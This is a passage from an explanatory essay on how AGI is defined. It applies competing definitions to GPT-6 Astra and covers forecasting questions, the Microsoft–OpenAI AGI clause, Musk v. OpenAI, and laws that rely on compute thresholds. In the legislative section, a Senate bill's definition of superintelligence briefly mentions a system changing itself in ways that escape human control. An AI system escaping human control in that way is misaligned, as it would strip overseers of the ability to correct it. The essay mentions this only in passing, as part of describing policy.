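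The calculation shows that human intelligence is not universal, but almost all the ways of sorting that it counts follow no pattern, and nobody would have a reason to learn them. LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objected to calling human-level intelligence "general". Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory does not settle much either, because an ordinary desktop computer with both could also compute anything computable.

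In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar accommodates the objection by requiring every claim of AGI to specify its mix of tasks. Under his definition, a system must learn to do most new tasks competently within a limited number of attempts, and experience of earlier tasks must improve its performance on later ones. Whether a system meets these requirements can depend on the mix of tasks.

He overstates one of his results, that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI. His proof gives some weight to a task the system fails, but that weight has to push the system's total failure rate above the limit the definition allows. If the limit is 5% and the system currently fails nothing, it still qualifies when tasks it fails make up 4% of the mix, but not when they make up 6%. A very small change can therefore disqualify only a system that is already close to the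 limit.

Majumdar also argues that no computer program can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This follows from a theorem about what programs can prove about other programs. Ordinary testing is still possible. If a tester draws 300 tasks at random from an agreed collection and a system passes them all, the tester can be about 95% confident that the system would fail no more than 1% of the collection, because a system that failed more would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

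Generality over the tasks people meet in this world is enough for most purposes, and the no-free-lunch theorems do not rule it out. They apply to performance averaged over every possible pattern, with each counted equally, but in the actual world objects persist and most things fall when dropped. A system can exploit such regularities, as people do. Legg and Hutter also assume regularities, since their formula gives more weight to simple environments.

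But someone still has to list the "tasks in this world" and decide how much weight each one gets. ARC Prize chose short games with coloured grids, which suit a fair comparison between people and machines. A hospital testing how quickly a system could learn the work of a new ward would choose very different tasks, and the same systems might rank in a different order on them.

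## Do the definitions agree about the same system?

Definitions of AGI that measure different things can still give the same answer about a particular system. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good case for checking whether they do. Within about two weeks, several prominent people had judged whether it was AGI, and their answers ranged from a plain yes to a plain no.

### What Brockman and Huang said

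OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made his claim at a press briefing on launch day, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and did not specify which definition he meant, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials.

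Brockman had explained his view at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the launch. He said that OpenAI had at first expected a moment when everyone would agree that a system was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that Astra, or the model just before or after it, would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A poll of people's thresholds could check that, but Brockman cited none.

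Brockman came closest to a criterion when the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. He replied that what mattered was whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and he considered it a detail whether it did so by changing the model's parameters or by writing itself notes. That detail can change a system's score for long-term memory in *A Definition of AGI*, depending on whether testers count the notes as part of the system. Brockman didn't specify how well the system had to learn. Earlier in the interview, he had praised Alan Turing for replacing the ill-defined question of machine intelligence with an operational test, but he proposed no such test for AGI.

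A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared in a post on X that AGI had arrived. Apart from congratulations, the post, quoted in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, mentions the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors used to train Astra, the four years from ChatGPT to Astra, and another 400,000 processors that would soon come online. These figures describe what went into Astra and how quickly the field has moved, but they aren't evidence of what the model can do.

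It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents in the earlier one. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* adds that he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless. Nvidia profits when companies buy more processors, which is a reason to want evidence for his claim, and he didn't supply any.

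### The tests that Astra had and had not taken

On 10 September the AGI Society, which represents the research field that adopted the term in the 2000s, compared Astra's published results with tests researchers had proposed over the decades. It started from the position that AGI has no generally accepted empirical test.

ARC Prize independently tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where it came close to a perfect score with one of two harnesses. OpenAI reported other results itself, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The differences between these percentages are little help in judging where Astra is strong or weak relative to people, because the tests differ in difficulty and a person might score far below Astra on all three.

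The society had no results from Astra for some of the oldest proposals. For Turing's conversation test, it cited evidence from earlier GPT models. An older model's success is fairly good evidence that a more capable successor would also pass, but developers also change how models talk between versions, which can affect how they do on Turing's test.

The society did the same for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain by its design. The test predates current AI and suits it poorly. Nobody can trace in detail how a large neural network arrives at an answer, so a generous judge could pass almost any language model. But a judge who accepted "it learned this from its training data" as an explanation could fail them all.

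Other proposals involve the physical world. In the Coffee Test, associated with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Astra could attempt this only if somebody connected it to a robot, and it might then fail because of the robot's hands.

The society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, which mathematicians had not yet checked independently. Astra translated the proof into a formal language and verified it.

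This matters because most definitions of AGI set a level that one system has to reach. Marcus and Brundage, for instance, require eight out of ten varied tasks, so two systems that each managed a different four would both fail. The objection has less force against economic definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" in the plural, and an employer could divide work between two models. A developer could also put both models behind a single interface that sent each problem to the better one. That would count as one system, but somebody would have to build and test it before claiming that it had all the abilities of its parts.

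### The case that AGI arrived in 2023

Brockman and Huang gave little argument for their verdict. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had made a better case three years earlier, when they argued in an essay that AGI had already arrived. In Musser's summary, they relied on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

Agüera y Arcas argues that a language model can be general even though, like a chess program, it learns a single task, because it can't predict the next word well without learning grammar and a great deal about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science whose solution would solve a class of others. A model that has mastered language can also use other software for tasks it does poorly.

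Some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but argues that language models are different, because nobody can cleanly separate their linguistic abilities from their reasoning.

His argument strongly supports breadth but leaves the level of performance almost entirely open. The models of 2023 would attempt nearly any task in words, and they did much of it badly. Morris and colleagues described the same models in much the same way, but rated ChatGPT only as an "Emerging AGI". The two groups disagreed less about what the models could do than about how well a general system must perform to count as AGI.

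### The replies to Brockman and Huang

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He said he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He thus used a strict aggregation rule, under which a single failure disqualifies a system. His prediction is easy to test and may well be right, given the uneven abilities of earlier models, but he didn't name a task that Astra had failed. He also doubted that there would ever be a single test for something meant to be general.

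Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that nobody had a stable enough definition or measure to support the claim, and concluded that she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI. But without a way to measure AGI, nobody can show that Astra hasn't achieved it either, so her premise better supports saying that the question has no answer until someone fixes a definition.

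Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is one user's experience, and it compares Astra with someone who has researched AI for decades, a higher standard than most definitions set. A system that equalled Goertzel on most of his work would be well above the median adult. His remark doesn't establish that Astra is such a system, because he said only that it had done nothing for him that he couldn't do, not that it could do everything he can.

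Joscha Bach objected to how much text and computing power current models need. He described a truly intelligent system that would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Bach may be right that such a machine is possible and more worth building, but by his description it would be a kind of superintelligence. No human meets that standard, so Astra's failure to meet it doesn't show that Astra is below human level.

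### One claim under five kinds of definition

These critics each applied a different standard. In a preprint from June 2026, three months before Astra's release, Aguilera Briones had tried to do this systematically by judging one claim under several kinds of definition. The claim was that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. No particular person had made it in those words. Aguilera Briones constructed it from arguments that were common between 2023 and 2025, and reached these verdicts:

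- **Performance on tasks:** the claim can succeed, provided that people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough and the systems really do better on them.
- **Economic substitution**, as in OpenAI's charter: undecided, because evidence about replacing workers was missing.
- **Levels of AGI:** no, because Morris and colleagues had placed such systems at "Emerging".
- **Human mental abilities**, as in *A Definition of AGI*: no, because the systems had severe gaps, above all in long-term memory.
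- **Efficiency of learning**, as in Chollet's definition: no, because the best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize contest had solved only 24% of the puzzles.

Aguilera Briones also considered a sixth position, held by people who think AGI should have no single definition and who decline to answer yes or no.

The claim seems stronger than it is because it mentions the well-educated adult. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues also compare systems to a well-educated adult, but they require a system to match that adult in all ten of their domains, while the claim is only about many tasks. Suppose a system beats the adult on 80 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 20, all of which depend on remembering things from one week to the next. The claim is true of that system, but the system would not be an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

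The performance definition, the only one under which the claim could succeed, was also the least well specified. Aguilera Briones rated each definition low, partial or high on whether it is testable, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies the standard of comparison, and stays stable over time. The performance definition was rated partial on testability and low on the other four criteria. The definitions based on mental abilities and on learning each got three high ratings and two partial ones. This pattern makes sense because someone who can choose the tasks after seeing the results will usually find a selection that supports a claim of success.

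A defender of the claim could reply that the stricter definitions require the wrong things. If a system can do most of the work an educated adult is paid for, it may seem perverse to reject it for failing an odd kind of puzzle. In the preprint, Aguilera Briones doesn't try to refute this reply, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, which its supporters should make openly instead of taking the choice for granted.

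The exercise has serious limits, most of which the preprint acknowledges. One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, constructed the claim and did all the scoring, and nobody has tested whether other evaluators would give the same ratings. Aguilera Briones also sorted the definitions in a second way and found a similar split, but this is weak evidence unless an independent person does the sorting.

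The evidence is also out of date. The 24% score understated what the best systems could do even in 2025, and the top score on the same benchmark has since risen above 95%, so the conclusion about learning needs new evidence. The conclusion about mental abilities depends on GPT-5, which is more than a year old.

### Verdicts on the strongest systems of 2026

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest systems of 2026, including Astra. "Not shown" means the published evidence does not establish that any of these systems qualifies.

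| Definition | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: open-ended breadth through language | AGI, since about 2023 | None, if breadth is enough |
| Better than a well-educated adult at many tasks | AGI, if people accept the tasks | A task list fixed in advance, with human scores |
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | A unit for "most" work; trials in real jobs |
| METR: expert-level automation of most non-physical work | Not shown | Reliable tests on projects that last months |
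| Levels of AGI | At least "Emerging"; "Competent" undecided | A task list and pass mark; scores from skilled adults |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Not shown | Scores in all ten domains, especially long-term memory |
| DeepMind's profile of ten faculties | No verdict possible | A threshold; scores from a representative sample of adults |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently as a human | Not shown | Tests with unclear goals and changing conditions |
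| Universal intelligence | No verdict possible | An agreed reference machine and pass mark |

The definitions do not agree. The system counts as AGI under two of the nine, one of them conditionally. None firmly rules it out, partly because some definitions lack a threshold and partly because nobody has published the relevant tests.

Astra would be easiest to rule out under *A Definition of AGI*, which requires a score of 100%. If Astra failed the tests of long-term memory, it would not be an AGI by that definition, whatever it scored elsewhere. Passing those tests would prove much less, because the testers would still have to check every other ability.

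It is harder to tell whether Astra meets the charter's definition. The most relevant results that OpenAI published at the launch were 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a workflow with many steps. Business Standard describes these results as only partly supporting OpenAI's claims about Astra's autonomy. Astra failed about two in five of the office tasks, but the charter's definition requires systems to outperform humans, so we would also need to know how often people fail the same tasks.

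GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, includes that human comparison. But Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a newsletter article, found no GDPval result for Astra in the launch announcement or in the system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. A high score would not have proved that Astra was AGI, as the newsletter accepts, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs. But it would have been better evidence that Astra met the charter's definition than a score on mathematics problems.

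### Facts and words

People can disagree about whether a system is AGI because they disagree about what it can do or because they use the term differently. One way to tell is to have them discuss the system without using the term and see whether they still disagree.

Agüera y Arcas and Bach disagree about whether a system that needed so much text should be called generally intelligent, and no further test of Astra would settle that.

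Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* could easily cause a similar dispute. Forrester, a research company that advises businesses, expects AGI to arrive in four stages and thinks that the first, "competent AGI", is now here. It describes a system at that stage as effective within a specific domain, under close supervision, on related tasks that last for days. Morris and colleagues use "Competent AGI" for a system that reaches the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. A system that was effective in only one domain would be narrow on their grid, and one that needed close supervision would hardly be "highly autonomous", as the charter requires. Even if Forrester is right about what Astra does, that would not show that Astra meets either of the other definitions.

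Walsh and Brockman have both kinds of disagreement. They may differ about whether AGI has to match every human ability, which is a question about the word. But Walsh also made a prediction about an eight-year-old, which testers could check by giving the same simple tasks to Astra and to a class of children. Employers could also find out whether a system can hold down an ordinary job for several months and whether it can keep what it learns there. Those factual questions would remain even if everyone stopped saying AGI, and the answers would bear on several rows of the table.

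Some claims are hard to place on either side. Goertzel's remark that Astra lacks a creative spark sounds like an observation about the model. But according to Axios, Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, and some people would call that creative. Until Goertzel specifies what a system would have to produce to show the spark, nobody can tell whether he disagrees with those people about Astra or only about the meaning of "creative".

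## What happens when a forecast, a contract or a law depends on the term?

People can disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI without settling the question. But a forecasting site that asks when AGI will arrive eventually has to award points, a company has to know whether it still owes its partner money, and a regulator has to know which developers a law covers. Forecasters have written detailed tests. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their method of deciding whether AGI had been reached several times in seven years and then apparently gave up. Legislators have mostly chosen to regulate something else.

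### Two forecasting questions

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has two long-running questions about AGI. Each has resolution criteria, the written conditions under which the site declares a question settled. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the older one. It originally had a bolder title. In that early form, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* defined AGI as a single system that could do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

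- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not settle it
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

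The second question, from August 2020, is harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a play-money prediction market, gives its criteria. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send images and audio
- assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, when connected to a suitable robot
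- score at least 75% in every subject of the exam benchmark MMLU, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt

Both questions require one unified system that can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question, so a developer can't qualify by bundling four separate programs. Unlike most definitions of AGI, the second question also requires physical work, in the Ferrari task. A system that could do every office job would still not meet the second question's criteria without a robot that could handle small plastic parts.

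The table shows the median forecasts at four dates. The earliest is from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the latest are from Metaculus' list of questions.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

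In October 2026, forecasters put a 25% chance on a weakly general system having appeared before 23 September of that year. They could give odds on a past date because the question resolves to the day somebody first publicly described a qualifying system, even if the judges recognise it only later. The forecast shows that they were unsure about existing systems as well as future ones.

### Why precise tests can still be hard to judge

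The older question has been open since 2020, although models have long been able to do some of the tasks it requires. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the required level, which was about 600 in 2016. But OpenAI has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model had seen fewer than ten SAT papers.

The Turing test criterion refers to the Loebner Prize, which held its last contest in 2019 and never awarded the silver medal. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". The AGI question refers only to a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so another test could take the contest's place, but somebody has to decide whether it is similar enough. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute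 conversations, whereas judges in the last traditional Loebner contests had up to 25 minutes.

A numerical threshold is only as reliable as the test it refers to. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions its researchers checked. Some of the official answers were wrong, so a system that knew virology perfectly would lose marks and might miss the 75% that the second Metaculus question requires in every subject.

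If there is a dispute over either question, its author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. For both questions, a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system meets the criteria is also enough. Greg Brockman's remark that he personally thought AGI had arrived would not be enough, because he didn't claim that Astra could pass these tests.

Even if a forecasting question resolves clearly, the result might not settle whether a system is AGI. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the market's creator will judge that the system that eventually satisfies the harder Metaculus question falls short of AGI. They put the chance at 76%, but there were only about seven of them, so the figure is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

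A question about what a company says is easier to settle. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was no. Anyone could have checked that by reading OpenAI's announcements, but the answer concerns the company's publicity rather than the model's ability. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection prepared for the funder Open Philanthropy, separates questions that suit a forecasting tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, and describes the boundary as fairly arbitrary.

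### Seventy years from a change of wording

Survey respondents need to understand a question in the same way, even though no judge is needed because nobody has to pay out on the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

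The combined forecasts gave even odds that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore how quickly employers would adopt the technology, so slow adoption can't explain the gap.

The dates for tasks and for occupations should be close together, and if anything the date for occupations should come first. An accountant's job is made up of tasks such as checking invoices, advising clients and deciding what to do next. Coordinating these is also a task, so machines that can do every task can do the whole job. The reverse doesn't follow, because some tasks are not part of any occupation.

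The survey assigned the two wordings at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps respondents who read "every task" thought of short pieces of work, like those in benchmarks, while those who read "every occupation" thought of a surgeon or a head teacher. The 69-year gap is much larger than the change from one survey to the next. The date for all tasks was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and a later wave moved it another five years earlier, to 2042. A headline about experts expecting AGI sooner can therefore depend more on which question the journalist picked than on any change in what experts believe.

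The Forecasting Research Institute set a more demanding standard for the panel of experts it surveyed in April and May 2026. Its definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047.

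Readers can easily miss the condition. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so they would consider AGI more likely than not only by some later date.

These experts' forecast is also not directly comparable with that of Metaculus users, which is twenty years earlier, because the two questions define AGI differently. The institute requires a system to beat nearly all professionals in every office job, while the harder Metaculus question requires it to pass four tests, one of them with a robot. Different people also answered the two questions, so we can't tell from the figures alone how much of the gap comes from the definitions. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute thinks the median expert is underestimating progress.

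### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, where he worked on policy. They agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
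4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
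10. Translate mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The threshold of eight lets a system fail only two tasks. Three of the tasks require work of prizewinning quality, so the system has to succeed at one or more of them. Very few people could do that, which puts the threshold far above the median adult.

The tasks also differ in how easy they are to judge. A proof checker gives everyone the same result on a translated proof, although somebody must confirm that the translation states the original theorem. A lawyer can look up every case in a brief. But nobody can prove by testing alone that a long program has no bugs. Nobel committees often wait decades to reward a discovery, so the judges of a bet that ends in 2027 would have to guess what a committee would eventually think. If a system had clearly done seven of the tasks, the bet could depend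 on one of these uncertain judgments.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI had far more money at stake. When they became partners in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

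According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost the wording of OpenAI's charter and has the same gaps, but the contract requires a single system to do the work, while the charter refers to "systems".

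A later agreement, from 2023, set a financial threshold for AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that under this agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

The reported wording concerns the ability to earn this sum, not actual profits. OpenAI could have argued that a new model had that ability before the model had made any sales, and Microsoft could have replied with a lower sales forecast. The companies would then have been arguing about business projections, despite the exact figure in the definition.

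Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). On 28 October OpenAI (2025) announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.
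- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service would also last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on AGI. They ran through 2032 and covered models developed after AGI.

The panel removed OpenAI's power to decide alone, but the announcement didn't specify what the experts would have to verify, who would choose them, or how they would vote. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* also raised these gaps. OpenAI still controlled the timing, because the process began only if it declared AGI. According to press reports, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20%. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year, a verdict one year earlier would have reduced what it owed Microsoft by $10 billion, so both companies would have had a strong reason to dispute the meaning of "most".

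The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* contrasts the new agreement with dismissive remarks about AGI that the companies' chief executives, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, had made earlier that year. Still, the clause survived at first. In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

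Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive.

The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both infer that the clause no longer applies. This inference is strong because the main payments and rights that had depended on AGI now follow other terms. The companies replaced the panel's verdict with a date and a sum of money, which they can apply without assessing a system's intelligence.

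### What the court decided in Musk v. OpenAI

In February 2024, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in a California state court and asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He dropped the case in June, before the court decided the question. In August he sued again in federal court, where the dispute centred on whether OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a charity.

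The federal case went to trial in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to reject Musk's claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found he had missed a three-year time limit and didn't rule on the merits. The verdict therefore provides no legal definition of AGI. According to DW, it was advisory but unanimous, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

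The court filings in the case show how easily the definition changes when nobody has to apply it. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". This omits the charter's requirements that AGI be autonomous and outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so a chess program would satisfy it. The loose wording did no harm there because the filing used it only to introduce OpenAI's mission, but it could have been very expensive in a licence.

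### Laws that mention AGI or superintelligence

American law has begun to use the term, mainly to tell officials to study AGI. President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for 2026 in December 2025. It orders the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, whose work includes analysing technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee can do this without a precise threshold for AGI.

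The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further and defines artificial superintelligence. Such a system would work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. Under this definition, a superintelligence need only match people in most domains, a level of performance that many other writers would call AGI. The bill uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, rather than this definition, to decide which developers must submit to government evaluation.

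A ban would need a much firmer criterion. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This description is clear enough for a petition, because signatories only have to agree on the general aim. It would not be enough to enforce a ban, because an inspector could confirm that a system met it only after someone had built the system, and the ban is meant to prevent that.

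People who draft enforceable bans therefore look for something they can measure earlier. A treaty proposed in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². These limits are far below what leading companies already use, so the treaty would stop a lot of development that might never lead to superintelligence. Its supporters accept this because they don't know how much computation is dangerous.

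Governments have also used the term "superintelligence" in the names of agreements and talks. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can appoint an auditor without deciding whether its models are superintelligent. The same month, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments could agree to meet without agreeing on a name for the subject, but a treaty that limited superintelligence would need a definition both accepted.

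### Computing power as a substitute

The European Union's AI Act has a legal category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" but none for AGI. Developers of these models must test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications).

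Engineers can estimate this number before training starts. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the parameters. The total is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. For DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives about 5.9 × 10²³, far below the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold.

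The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Two engineers with the same records should calculate nearly the same amount of computing, but that amount doesn't measure what the model can do. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing, so a small new model may be more dangerous than a large old one. Llama 3.1 is still above the threshold, although newer models have long surpassed it in capability.

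The act allows for such errors. If a model crosses the threshold, it is up to the developer to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it first has to make the case from other evidence, such as benchmark results and the number of users. It can change the threshold as technology advances.

Microsoft and OpenAI used the same substitute in their October 2025 agreement. If Microsoft built its own models with OpenAI's technology before a declaration of AGI, those models had to stay within limits on computing power.

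### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI developers have based their own rules on specific abilities, which are closer to what people fear. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards at each level, regardless of how well the model performs in unrelated fields such as tax law.

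OpenAI applied these thresholds while people were arguing about AGI. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model and limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Brockman's remark about AGI two days later led to no such restriction.

Ability thresholds still require judgement. "Many" and "well-defended" are as vague as the charter's "most", and OpenAI itself writes the framework, tests the model and judges the results. But the vague words apply to a much narrower range of abilities. Security experts can count how many of a sample of hardened systems a model breaks into, without deciding whether hacking matters more than long-term memory. However, a set of such thresholds can miss a danger that nobody thought to list, which a broad measure of ability might have picked up.

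### What a judge can work with

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care. Courts handle a vague standard like this well because they apply it to thousands of drivers, and each decision helps with the next. A clause about AGI would be triggered only once. The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI planned would have had no earlier verdicts to follow, and each company would have had billions of dollars at stake in how the clause was interpreted.

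A rule avoids this problem but gives some wrong answers. Many countries let people vote at 18 because officials can read a birth date but can't easily measure political maturity. Some 17-year-olds would vote more thoughtfully than some adults, but the rule is easy to apply and hard to cheat. A computing threshold is similar, and it is reasonable when crossing it means only extra tests and paperwork. It would be a poor basis for ending a company's rights to a technology, because the developer could cross it by running useless computation.

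A judge also needs to know what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Metaculus can declare a question ambiguous, but a court has to rule for one side. OpenAI had no proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, but treated it as High by default and applied the safeguards. The published terms of the October 2025 agreement set no such default for a panel of experts that could not agree. The revenue share would presumably have continued in that case, and Microsoft would have gained from every delay.

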